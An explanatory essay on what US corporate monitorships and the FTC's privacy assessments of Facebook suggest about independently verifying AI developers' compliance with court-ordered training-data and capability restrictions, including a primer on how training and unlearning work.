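# What corporate monitorships teach about verifying AI developers' compliance with training restrictions

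## Monitors, training restrictions and what it means to remove something from a model

A corporate monitor is an independent outsider, usually paid by the company, who checks whether the company is complying with a settlement or order and reports the findings to an authority. A monitorship consists of the monitor's mandate, powers, term and reports. The first modern example dates from 1994, when Prudential Securities, an American brokerage, settled a fraud case. The practice spread a decade later. In *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, Ford and Hess counted at least 44 monitorships that the US Department of Justice had imposed by 2009, nearly all from 2003 onwards.

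A training restriction is a binding rule that bars certain data from being used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or bars a model from having a certain capability. Regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data. An authority that gives such an order may want someone other than the developer to confirm compliance, and a monitor is an obvious candidate. Whether a monitor could do this depends on how monitorships work and on what is meant by "removing" something from a model, which can mean several different things.

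### How a monitorship works

Many American monitorships come out of a deferred prosecution agreement, a contract in which prosecutors hold off a criminal case while the company meets set conditions. The standard definition of a monitor is in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, a memo by Craig Morford (2008), then acting deputy attorney general. It describes the monitor as an independent third party, neither an employee nor an agent of the company or the government. In *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship*, the legal scholar Veronica Root (2014) questioned the monitor's independence from the government, arguing that companies and the public see the monitor as the government's agent and that the agreements fit that role.

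The company and the government both influence the choice of monitor. Khanna and Dickinson (2007), in *The Corporate Monitor*, reviewed 25 early agreements and found that most left the selection to mutual agreement, though they thought the agency effectively chose because of what it could threaten. Most of the monitors they could identify were former judges, prosecutors or Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers. The Justice Department's Criminal Division has since set out a procedure in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025). The company first proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite. Prosecutors interview them all and send a recommendation through a committee and the head of the division to the office of the deputy attorney general, which must approve it. Each candidate certifies that they have no ties to the company, and the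 company promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards, where Morford had asked for one. For criminal antitrust cases, *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) allows for the court or its probation office to make the selection in some cases.

The company pays the monitor, usually by the hour, and often provides office space and assistants. Galeotti added a budget and a cap on hourly rates, and prosecutors must approve a cost estimate before each phase of the monitor's review.

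*Compliance Monitors* (2021), a set of slides from the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists a monitor's usual methods: reading documents, observing on site, interviewing employees and testing procedures. The agreement determines how far a monitor can use them. The Department of Justice's standing rules, in *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, call for a written mandate and a workplan at the outset, and tell monitors to alert prosecutors promptly if the company denies them information or people they need. About a third of the agreements that Khanna and Dickinson read gave the monitor broad powers. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, the chief executive and the general counsel both lost their jobs after the monitor recommended it. The 2013 agreement with the French oil company Total, which Root quoted, was much narrower. Total's monitor was to rely as far as possible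 on documents that Total provided, could use Total's own audits, and did not have to review every line of business.

The usual mandate fits a training restriction badly in two ways. Monitors mostly judge whether a company's policies and internal controls will prevent a repeat of the offence, and Morford wrote that the mandate "is not to investigate historical misconduct", although knowing the history may help. But whether a particular model learned from particular books is a question about the model itself and its past, so a court that wants it answered has to write it into the mandate.

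The monitor's reports normally go to both the company and the government. If the company rejects a recommendation, the monitor or the company should tell prosecutors why, and prosecutors can count the refusal against the company. The monitor should report new misconduct by senior managers, or obstruction of justice, directly to the government. The Department of Justice's 2010 *Additional Guidance on the Use of Monitors in DPAs and NPAs* added that agreements should explain what role the department could play in disputes between the monitor and the company. A Corporate Enforcement Section within the department will oversee companies' compliance with criminal resolutions, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026). The public may not see any of the monitor's reports. When a trial judge decided to unseal a report by the monitor of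 the bank HSBC, an appeals court reversed the decision (Washington Legal Foundation, 2018).

Monitorship terms are normally one to three years, and the longest that Khanna and Dickinson found was five. The government can usually extend the term if the company has not met its obligations. It can also end the monitorship early, for instance if the company has left the line of business where the trouble arose. After the Criminal Division's 2025 policy, some monitorships ended early while others continued, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025).

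No company gets a monitor automatically. Under Galeotti's memo, prosecutors first ask whether a regulator could supervise the company instead and how good its compliance programme already is. They also require the company's leaders to certify personally, at the end of the agreement, that the programme is effective. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate such programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use what it calls "Super Intelligence". Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force behind the guidance, urged these companies to "welcome independent testing".

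### Assessors, auditors and inspectors

An assessor is an outside firm that periodically reviews a company's controls under a regulator's order. The company hires and pays the assessor, much as it does a monitor, but the assessor's mandate is narrower. An assessor might certify every two years that a privacy programme exists and works as described. A monitor can usually also look for the cause of a failure, recommend changes and follow up on them.

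A financial auditor works in ordinary times, when no one has established wrongdoing. Root classed auditors as gatekeepers, who lend a company their reputation and can block it by withholding consent, for example by refusing to sign the accounts. A monitor arrives after a failure and has no comparable signature to withhold. Auditors can also rely on published accounting standards, whereas a monitor's checklist comes from a negotiation with the company.

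Government inspectors are public employees. Their powers come from statute, so the company neither picks them nor agrees their workplan.

A court can also appoint its own agent. After a federal court found that Texas was subjecting prisoners to cruel and unusual punishment, it appointed a special master who could hold hearings and find facts, with several monitors to assist. Root distinguished such court-appointed monitors from corporate ones because they answer to a judge, but they may be the closer comparison for a training restriction imposed by a court.

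### How a model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The computation uses the model's weights, which are billions of learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The weights start out random, so the model's output is random at first too.

Training corrects them little by little. The software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In symbols, each step replaces the weights *w* with

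$$w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

where *L* is the prediction error on the batch, ∇*L* points in the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Then the next batch comes in. Later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, use different measures of error but adjust the same weights.

Training on a page of a book slightly changes a great many of the model's weights, and these changes are mixed in with those from all the other training text. There is normally no block of weights that holds one book and nothing else. A model is also too small to contain everything it trains on. A fairly small model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. If it trains on 10 trillion tokens at about four bytes of text each, it processes 40 terabytes, or 2,500 times its own size. It can still contain some of that text, and models do sometimes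 reproduce passages word for word, especially passages that occurred many times in the training data.

Deleting a book's file does not change a model already trained on the book, because the weights are stored in separate files and the model does not open the book's file when it runs. Some products look up documents while they answer, and deleting a document changes what those products can find, but it does not change the weights. The developer also cannot simply subtract the change that training on the book made to the weights. The size and direction of that change depended on the weights' values at the time, and every later change depended on the values that resulted.

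The straightforward remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the book, which is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is an attempt to avoid that cost by changing the trained model to remove a capability or the effect of chosen data. Researchers define success more formally, by comparing the changed model with one that was never trained on the data.

### Four meanings of "removed"

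Suppose a court finds that a developer copied 5,000 medical textbooks from a pirate site and trained a model on them. It orders the developer to remove the books and appoints a monitor to confirm that this has happened. Some months later the developer reports that the books are gone. It could be making any of four claims:

- *File deletion*: the books no longer exist in the developer's storage.
- *Training exclusion*: the developer did not use the books in the training that produced a given model.
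- *Influence removal*: a model that once trained on the books now behaves as if it had never seen them.
- *Capability removal*: the model can no longer do the prohibited thing, whatever it trained on. Say the court was also worried about patients and prohibited the model from recommending drug doses.

These come apart easily.

| What the developer did | File deletion | Training exclusion | Influence removal | Capability removal |
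|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped every copy of the books and kept the old model | True | False | False | False |
| Trained a new model without the books, but left a copy in a backup | False | True | Does not arise | False |
| Wiped the books and altered the old model until it behaved like one that had never seen them | True | False | True | False |
| Kept the books and altered the old model until it could not recommend doses, though it still completes passages from them | False | False | False | True |

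In the third row, a model can behave as if it had never seen the medical books and still recommend doses because the books were not its only source. Drug labels, open-access journals and patient forums contain much of the same information, so a model trained without the books would still have learned a good deal of medicine. Influence removal reduces the old model's knowledge only to that level. This may be all that a publisher with a copyright claim wants, but a health regulator would have gained very little.

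Training exclusion also has a loophole. The developer could have the old model write a million practice questions on medicine and train a new model on those. The claim that no textbook was used to train the new model would be literally true, but the new model would still have learned some of the textbooks' content through the questions. Whether that counts as using the books depends on how the court worded its order.

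File deletion is harder than it sounds because a book in a training pipeline rarely stays a single file. The developer will have the original scan, the extracted text, a cleaned version, a version split into tokens, and perhaps a copy with a contractor. Deletion can also make the other claims harder to check, since a monitor testing whether the model still recites the books needs the text for comparison. Here the publishers could supply it, but if the prohibited data were private patient records, the developer might have held the only convenient copy.

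The monitor would need different evidence for each claim. Checking file deletion means searching storage systems. For training exclusion, the main evidence is data provenance, the record of where training data came from and which models were trained on it, but the developer wrote that record. Checking influence removal requires comparing the model with one that was not trained on the books, and such a model may not exist. For capability removal, someone has to try hard to get the model to give a dose, and a failed attempt could just mean that they did not try hard enough.

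### Three questions for any overseer

Outsiders have checked companies for bribery, privacy failures, emissions fraud and much else, and the same three questions are worth asking about each arrangement.

An overseer's independence depends partly on who chose it, who paid it, and whether it hoped for more work of the same kind. An overseer that is formally independent at the start can still be captured, meaning that it drifts towards the interests of the company it oversees over months of working closely with the same people.

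An honest monitor can still miss things if it has to rely on documents the company selected, as Total's monitor largely did. In the textbook case, it would matter a great deal whether the monitor could search the storage systems and query the model directly, or could only read the developer's account of having done so. Root pointed out that employees may hesitate to volunteer information to a monitor, because the monitor owes the company no duty of confidentiality and their conversations are not legally privileged.

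A company may behave well only while a monitor is watching, and most monitors leave within three years. An AI developer may have replaced the model in question several times by then. It could also delete the textbooks in March while the monitor watches, and in June buy a large collection of web text that contains the same books.

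## The record of US corporate monitors on effect, duration and independence

American prosecutors had been imposing monitors for well over a decade when Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, measured whether companies broke fewer laws under one. They knew of no earlier attempt. They collected 193 deferred prosecution and nonprosecution agreements that the Justice Department had reached with publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Under a nonprosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charges and no judge has a role. Of the 193 agreements, 59 required a monitor, nearly half of them in foreign bribery cases. The companies in the other 134 had no monitor, though most had promised reforms, and they served as the comparison group.

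The researchers counted later lawbreaking using Violation Tracker, the nonprofit Good Jobs First's database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. It listed 8,820 violations by these companies between 2000 and 2019, with a mean of 46 per company and a median of 20. More than three-fifths of the violations were breaches of employment or environmental law.

### Fewer violations under a monitor

Gallo and colleagues compared how violations changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Leaving out some control variables, their model is

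$$\ln V_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \gamma_1 D_{it} + \gamma_2 A_{it} + \beta_1 M_i D_{it} + \beta_2 M_i A_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*V* is the number of violations by company *i* in year *t*. *M* is 1 for a company that had to accept a monitor and 0 for the others. *D* is 1 while the agreement is in force, and *A* is 1 in the years after it ends. α accounts for permanent differences between companies, δ accounts for changes that affect every company in a given year, and ε is the error. β₁ is then the extra change at monitored companies during the agreement, and β₂ is the extra change afterwards.

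The main estimate of β₁, −0.267, means 23% fewer violations, since e^−0.267 is about 0.77. Versions with different controls gave reductions of 18% to 25%. After the agreement ended, the difference was small, and Gallo and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. They concluded that companies return to their earlier level of violations once the monitor leaves.

The paper's estimate of 8 to 12 fewer violations per company looks too high. It seems to come from applying the percentage reduction to all 46 violations that the average company committed over 20 years. The average agreement with a monitor lasted only 31 months. A company offending at the average rate would have committed about six violations in that time, so the monitor's presence prevented about one or two.

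### How solid the result is

Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random. Companies that got a monitor had paid larger penalties on average and had fewer independent directors, and companies that reported their own wrongdoing were about 20 percentage points less likely to get one. A group of companies that starts out unusually bad may improve without any help. But violations had followed similar paths at companies with and without monitors before the agreements. Violations at the monitored companies also rose again after the monitor left, which recovery from an unusually bad period would not explain.

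Gallo and colleagues also compared monitored companies with similar unmonitored ones in several ways. They matched companies on traits such as size, penalty and board independence, and they reweighted the comparison group to resemble the monitored group. In another comparison, they matched agreements on the wording of the required reforms, so that both companies in a pair had made much the same promises but only one had a monitor checking them.

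| Comparison | During the agreement | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 23% fewer violations | 9% fewer |
| Matched on company and agreement traits | 25% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Comparison group reweighted | 27% fewer | 2% fewer |
| Matched on the wording of reforms | 18% fewer | 2% fewer |

The drop during the monitorship appears in every row, although it is only weakly significant in the last. The researchers calculate that unmeasured differences between the groups would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the drop. Such differences are also a less likely explanation because appointments depended partly on which administration was in office, which has little to do with the company.

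The return to old habits is less certain. None of the figures in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are imprecise. For the first row, the 95% confidence interval implied by the published numbers runs from 26% fewer violations to 12% more, so the whole improvement could have lasted, although the two lowest estimates make that unlikely. The effect probably fades, but exactly how much is unknown.

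A drop in recorded violations could also mean that regulators eased off while a monitor was in place. Gallo and colleagues checked this against inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant difference between the groups. This offers limited reassurance, because among companies that the agency inspected at all, the estimate was roughly a fifth fewer inspections under a monitor, with a margin of error that just included zero. The researchers had no similar count for the agencies that enforce employment law, which recorded the largest share of the violations.

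The data have other limits. The database contains only offences that an agency caught and penalised, so a monitor who uncovered old offences would raise the count, and a company that got better at hiding offences would lower it. The researchers also assumed that the monitor was present for the whole life of the agreement, which is usually but not always true. And all the companies were publicly listed, whereas an AI developer may be privately owned.

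Gallo and colleagues counted how often companies broke any law. The drop in violations remained when they left out violations of the type that had led to the agreement, so a monitor appointed over bribery may have made a company more careful in general. That is useful, but a court enforcing a training restriction needs a correct finding of fact. The study's biggest gap for this purpose is that it had no data on how often monitors' findings were correct.

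### Longer terms and experienced monitors

If a monitor's effect fades, an obvious remedy is to keep the monitor longer. Gallo and colleagues found some support for this, but only on an indirect measure. They suspected that monitors work by changing what managers care about, so they looked for signs of this in earnings calls, where executives take questions from investment analysts. They used a program to identify words that tend to occur near "ethics" and "compliance", then scored the unscripted part of each call by how often those words came up.

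At monitored companies the score rose by about a quarter during the monitorship, relative to the comparison group. The increase was 0.261 during the agreement and 0.273 after it, against an average score of 1.1. The researchers concluded that this increase faded too, but their estimates do not show a fall. The later estimate is not statistically significant because it is noisier.

Within the monitored group, ethics talk stayed higher after the monitor left if the agreement had run longer or if the monitor had done the job before, as about a quarter of monitors had. Both links are statistically weak. Violations showed no link with either length or experience, but with only 59 monitorships, the analysis could easily have missed one. The lasting ethics talk may also reflect vocabulary that executives picked up over three years with a monitor, rather than better conduct. An authority that wants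 a longer term for an AI developer cannot yet show that longer terms reduce lawbreaking.

Longer terms would also cost more. Drawing on press reports and conversations with lawyers, Gallo and colleagues estimated that a typical monitorship costs the company $30 million to $50 million, including the monitor's team. One reportedly cost $130 million. They also found that monitored companies applied for fewer patents after the monitor left, and that investors put a lower value on the patents those companies received. The patent results are only weakly significant and depend on the same imperfect comparison as the study's other results, but an AI developer could cite them to argue against a monitor.

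### Zimmer and the choice of monitor

The best-known dispute over a monitor's independence concerned Zimmer Holdings, a medical device maker that prosecutors had investigated for paying kickbacks to doctors. Chris Christie, then the US attorney for New Jersey, gave the monitorship to a firm headed by John Ashcroft, the former attorney general. Christie had worked under Ashcroft at the Justice Department. No other firm could bid, and neither a judge nor the public reviewed the experience of Ashcroft's firm with health-care companies.

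Todd Haugh, a business-school professor, and Hui Chen, a compliance adviser, retold the story in *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025). One of Zimmer's lawyers described the fee in an email to Christie's office as a flat monthly rate with "no questions asked". Ashcroft's firm billed $7.5 million in the first five months, and the final cost was between $28 million and $52 million. Each payment request had a single line for services rendered, and at a congressional hearing in March 2008 one member called it "a ransom note not a billing statement".

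Haugh and Chen doubted that the monitorship did much good, because Zimmer came under another monitor a few years later for bribing foreign officials, and again after breaking that second agreement. This is a little unfair to Ashcroft, because the first bribery settlement was with Biomet, a competitor that Zimmer did not buy until 2015, three years after Biomet had settled. That settlement is therefore poor evidence of the first monitor's lasting effect on Zimmer.

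The Zimmer affair was about a prosecutor favouring his former boss. Capture of a monitor by the company it oversees is a separate problem, which a rule against favouritism may do nothing to prevent. Morford's 2008 memo, issued days before the hearing, dealt mainly with favouritism and took the final choice of monitor away from individual US attorneys.

The rule seems to have worked within its limited scope. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported to Congress in *Corporate Crime* (2009) that prosecutors had followed the new procedure in all four selections they had completed since the memo. Of the 42 monitors up to then, 23 had once worked for the Justice Department, though they had left an average of 13 years before their selection. Some companies wanted monitors with that background, while others worried that they would not be impartial. GAO also heard from 13 companies that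 had been through a monitorship, and more than half complained about the cost or about the scope or amount of the monitor's work. Some did not know they could complain to the department, and others were reluctant to.

### Capture and the conditions for it

Ford and Hess studied monitors' independence through 20 telephone interviews in the summer of 2008. Nearly half were with corporate monitors, and the rest were with regulators, compliance consultants and monitors from other fields. No official of a monitored company took part, so the interviews mostly record how overseers see themselves.

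The interviewees were not very worried about independence. Monitors and regulators both said that a monitor's reputation and integrity protect against capture. Many monitors felt that they ultimately answered only to themselves. One interviewee found this alarming, since monitors can "miss things" and overcharge like anyone else.

Ford and Hess worried more about timid monitorships than about corrupt ones. Monitors with similar mandates did very different jobs. Some spoke only to senior managers, while others made surprise visits to branch offices and sat in on meetings. The monitor at America Online had a mandate to review internal controls and interpreted it as covering the company's culture. Another monitor, with essentially the same duties, told Ford and Hess it was hard to know what "culture" meant.

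Discussions of the workplan favour the narrow reading. The company has good reason to prefer a quick review of written policies, the prosecutor may not know what else to ask for, and the monitor, usually a lawyer, may be most comfortable with documents. A later article, *Corporate Monitorships and New Governance Regulation* (Ford and Hess, 2011), argued that this working environment pushes many monitorships towards preserving the status quo. This can happen even if the company has captured neither the monitor nor the prosecutor. A monitor at an AI developer could likewise review an excellent policy on training data and never look at what the data contained.

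Bristol-Myers Squibb's monitorship shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has captured its monitor or the monitor has simply failed. The drug company had hired Frederick Lacey, a former federal judge, as an adviser before he became its official monitor in 2005. That appeared to be a conflict of interest, but Lacey recommended dismissing the chief executive who had hired him. His final report in 2007 praised the company's "outstanding global compliance program". Three months after the monitorship ended, the company agreed to pay more than $515 million to settle a new federal case over drug pricing and marketing. Some of the conduct in that case dated from Lacey's time as monitor.

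Lacey got the chief executive fired, so he was hardly captured by the company. He had been appointed over a securities fraud, and the new case concerned a different part of the business. But the company had been breaking the law while he was its monitor, and according to Ford and Hess, the US attorney still agreed to the new settlement partly because of his account of how much the compliance programme had improved.

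Haugh and Chen argued that much of the trouble arises because nobody has defined what a successful monitorship is. They also criticised the Criminal Division for letting the company nominate all the candidates without an open call, and noted that there are no public standards for fees and no standard methods for doing the work. They liked that a proposed plea agreement with Boeing would have invited public applications for the role of monitor, but a judge rejected the agreement because of its provisions on selecting the monitor.

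Their remedy starts with measuring how employees behave before the monitor changes anything, and again afterwards. They would pay monitors for proven results instead of by the hour, and they suggested a federal Office of Monitorships to set standards and keep a record of what monitors learn. But if the monitor also does the measuring, paying for results would let the monitor earn more by reporting an improvement.

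Capture could easily happen under these conditions. Direct evidence of it would be a monitor who knowingly left a violation out of a report, or one whose reports grew milder while the company's conduct did not improve. Neither Ford and Hess nor Haugh and Chen describe such a case, and secrecy would make one hard to find.

Some evidence suggests that monitors are independent of the companies they oversee. Violations fell while monitors were in place, which would be surprising if companies expected their monitors to cover for them. As Gallo and colleagues noted, a monitor also serves a fixed term agreed with the government, whereas a company can replace its auditor at will.

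### The case for monitors

Monitors look better when compared with the alternatives. Prosecuting a company can destroy it, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose collapse put 28,000 people out of work. Prosecutors could check the reforms themselves, but one former prosecutor told Ford and Hess that prosecutors' offices have "no experience or skills" for judging a company's internal governance. The third option is to leave the company alone, which means trusting managers who have already failed once.

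Veronica Root Martinez (earlier published as Veronica Root) made a related point in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Authorities appoint a monitor when neither they nor the public believe that the company can fix its own problems. Credible information from an outsider is then quite valuable, even if the monitor never reforms anyone.

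A monitor can also give more influence to the people inside a company who already want to comply. One chief compliance officer had the monitor include the officer's recommendations in the monitor's report, and management and the board then felt bound to accept plans they might otherwise have resisted. An AI developer may well have similar disagreements, for instance between staff who want to delete an old dataset and researchers who want to keep it.

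Root Martinez was less happy with who is chosen as a monitor. Authorities still appoint mostly lawyers and former prosecutors, even when the underlying failure was in engineering or finance. Several monitors told Ford and Hess that they hire specialists, but some compliance consultants doubted that this solves the problem, because a monitor may not realise which expertise is missing. The gap in expertise would be wide for a training restriction, since much of the evidence lies in storage systems and model weights.

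### The dispute over HSBC's report

If monitors' reports were public, outsiders could judge the monitors as well as the companies. HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 as part of a deferred prosecution agreement over money laundering, and in January 2016 a district judge ordered the monitor's report published with some passages blacked out.

HSBC had warned that publication would damage the monitor's access to information. It argued that foreign regulators, who had consented to the monitor's work in their countries, would probably withdraw that consent if they could not control which parts stayed confidential. The monitor would then lose access to protected data. HSBC also argued that employees would speak less freely if readers might be able to trace remarks to them. An appeals court reversed the order in 2017 on the narrower ground that the report was not a judicial document. Another appeals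 court had ruled the same way in 2013 on reports about the insurer AIG.

Before the reversal, Root argued in *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports* that if judges began to publish monitors' reports, companies and prosecutors could switch to nonprosecution agreements, leaving no judge to oversee the monitorship. She thought that even light court supervision was a useful check on capture and cronyism, and that reformers should hesitate before risking it. Because the appeals court reversed the order, nobody found out whether companies and prosecutors would have switched.

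Most of the monitors whom Ford and Hess interviewed also preferred secrecy. One had found employees "hungry to talk" and doubted that they would have been so willing if they had thought a newspaper story might follow. But secrecy also meant that monitors could not read one another's reports, so each had to work out methods from scratch at the company's expense. Ford and Hess asked the Securities and Exchange Commission for reports under the Freedom of Information Act in 2006 and 2008, and the agency refused.

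A monitor's report can be published in part. The executive summary of Lacey's final report on Bristol-Myers Squibb was made public, and so was a redacted report by the monitor of a New Jersey medical university. HSBC's objections apply most strongly to interview notes and customer data, and much less to a monitor's conclusion or a list of the checks behind it. An outsider would most need that conclusion and list to judge the work.

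### When the government changes its mind

A monitorship can also end early because the government has changed its policy. In 2018 the Criminal Division told prosecutors to use monitors only where there was a "demonstrable need". In 2021, under the next administration, the deputy attorney general dropped the suggestion that monitors should be the exception. The division reversed the policy again in May 2025 with a new memo, which replaced memos from 2009, 2018 and 2023, according to *The Exception, Not the Rule* on the legal site Mondaq.

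Galeotti's May 2025 memo on monitors came with a second memo on enforcement priorities. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), the two memos together mean that prosecutors should impose a monitor only where they cannot expect the company to build an effective compliance programme, or to avoid repeating the offence, without "such heavy-handed intervention". Prosecutors should also weigh whether a repeat offence would significantly harm US interests. The monitor, the company and the prosecutors must meet at least twice a year. These meetings may prevent the kind of billing that Zimmer faced, but they also give the company a regular opportunity to argue for a smaller review.

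The division also announced that it would review every existing monitorship to see whether it was still necessary. Companies that had agreed to a three-year term could now hope to leave early without any change to their agreements. Haugh and Chen noted that the monitorship of Glencore, a commodities trader, had ended early even before the new memo came out.

Under the 2025 policy, a strong compliance programme is a reason not to appoint a monitor, so an AI developer that satisfies the department's December 2026 guidance may never get one.

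If companies behave better mainly while a monitor is present, ending a monitorship early loses much of its benefit. A court-appointed monitor is better protected from early termination, because the company or the government would have to persuade the judge to end the term. Some trustees whom courts placed in mob-controlled labour unions had no end date.

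## Facebook's privacy assessors under the FTC orders

A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, required Facebook to obtain an outside privacy assessment every two years for 20 years. The order settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about how much of their information third-party apps could see. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor, and PwC judged the company's privacy controls effective in each of its first three reports. The third report covered February 2015 to February 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

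### What the FTC expected

The FTC had promised something closer to an investigation. Megan Gray (2018), a former FTC employee, collected the agency's early statements in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*. David Vladeck, then the agency's head of consumer protection, said auditors would make sure companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". The agency wrote in 2012 that the auditor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had adequately protected users' information throughout each two-year period.

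The FTC needed the privacy assessments to work. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, argued in a 2016 article that the biggest companies are too rich for ordinary fines to matter, so regulators resort to monitoring. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments* reprinted the article's abstract.

The order required less than the FTC's statements suggested. Facebook had to maintain a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and the assessor had to judge that programme. The assessor could do this without tracing what had happened to a particular set of data.

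### The 2017 opinion

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had used an app to collect data from as many as 87 million Facebook users. On 11 December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that he might have passed data to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook banned the app and demanded that everyone who held the data delete it. The report and Facebook's response came about ten months into the period that PwC was assessing.

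PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of privacy for the whole two years. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed to Catch Cambridge Analytica* quoted the full sentence, which ends with the qualification that the opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion".

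Outsiders cannot tell whether PwC knew about Cambridge Analytica. More than half of the public report's 54 pages are completely blacked out, and the rest do not show whether Facebook told PwC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018). A redacted passage may discuss the affair, but if so, it did not change PwC's conclusion.

Facebook's *Questions for the Record* (2018), a set of written answers to a Senate committee, describes the company's privacy programme as a set of more than 40 controls that "does not function to flag specific incidents such as Cambridge Analytica". Facebook also denied breaking the order, arguing that users had authorised Kogan's app, that the order let apps collect data about users' friends, and that the company had no duty to report such incidents to the FTC. The dispute ended in a $5 billion settlement.

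### How PwC reached a clean opinion

PwC's reports were attestations, in which a company's managers make written assertions about their own controls and an accountant gives an opinion on whether those assertions hold. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) said that nine assertions defined its programme, supported by 61 controls. Facebook's managers wrote the standard as well as the claim to have met it. Gray quoted the assessor's statement that "Facebook management developed the company-specific criteria".

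Accountants already had a detailed published standard, the generally accepted privacy principles. Facebook told the Senate that these principles informed its programme, but Gray thought Facebook's assertions bore no resemblance to them. She borrowed a security expert's comparison, in which the company high-jumps over "a bar of their own design" and the assessor certifies the jump.

PwC then tested the controls. Its 2017 report listed Facebook's control activities along with PwC's tests and results, but redactions hide most of the detail. The assessor's report on Google, which was under a similar order, revealed slightly more about method. It described a mix of "inquiry, observation, inspection, and/or examination", and Gray pointed out that "inquiry" can mean just asking employees whether management's assertions are true. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*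 (2019) reports that written policies often count as evidence because the accounting profession's standards require only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion. A congressional staffer told MLex that assessors check whether new employees attend privacy training, but not whether they follow the rules afterwards.

Gray used passwords to illustrate the difference between reviewing a control and testing it. A reviewer reads the policy and confirms that it requires strong passwords, while a tester tries to set up an account with a weak one. Neither would learn whether an intruder had broken in last year without examining the logs.

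An assessor could have missed Cambridge Analytica in the same way. Suppose one of Facebook's controls for ensuring that app developers followed its terms was to investigate suspected violations and act on them. Facebook did investigate Kogan and ban his app, so an assessor could have marked that control as working, even though the data had already left Facebook. Gray also saw no sign in the public versions that either Facebook or Google mapped where users' information went. Without such a map, an assessor has little chance of noticing that some of it has gone where it shouldn't. Gray's evidence, like everyone else's, is limited by the redactions, which could conceal a map.

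PwC's assessment left out some of Facebook's business. In June 2015 FTC lawyers asked how PwC had dealt with companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it. PwC said it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. Facebook had bought the messaging service WhatsApp during the two years the assessment covered, but the redactions hide which companies counted as independent. The FTC asked about acquisitions again in 2017. This time Facebook wrote the explanation, and PwC confirmed in a short letter that the explanation was consistent with PwC's report.

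Gray noted that the order let the FTC demand the records behind an assessment and expect an answer within ten days.

### The control that Facebook replaced

PwC did find a serious weakness once, in its first assessment in 2013. Facebook let phone makers retrieve users' data so that they could build Facebook features into their devices. PwC examined the partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones and found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these partners complied with its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018).

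Facebook responded by replacing the control, which had involved checking that manufacturers complied, with one that required them to agree to its data policy. PwC reported no exceptions to the new control in the next two assessments. Facebook disclosed this in a 2018 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, so it does not have to be guessed from redacted pages.

PwC reported the weakness and the FTC received the report in 2013, so this does not look like capture in the usual sense. The problem was that Facebook could change the control PwC was testing. Even an honest assessor will then produce a clean result by faithfully testing whatever control the company has written.

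With Google, too, the FTC learned of the problem from the press. It brought a case after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. PwC, then Google's assessor, had given the company a clean report in 2012. Such a report can help a company. In a 2015 case against the identity-protection firm LifeLock, one FTC commissioner argued in dissent that the agency should not fault a company's data security when an outside assessor had approved it.

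By 2019 Vladeck had changed his mind about the orders. "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently," he told MLex.

### The 2020 order

The order that came out of the $5 billion settlement took effect in 2020. It changed three parts of the arrangement:

- *Selection*: Facebook still hires and pays the assessor, but the FTC can remove the assessor as well as approve it. The FTC had already needed to approve assessors under the old order. Its chairman told a senator in 2019 that it had "effectively removed" Facebook's by declining to approve it again, according to Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019).
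- *Reliance on management*: The assessor may not rely primarily on management's assertions, and has to gather, sample and test evidence itself.
- *Reporting*: The assessor also deals directly with an independent privacy committee of Facebook's board. The first report went to that committee, the FTC and the Justice Department, as Facebook's privacy chief Protti (2021) described in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*.

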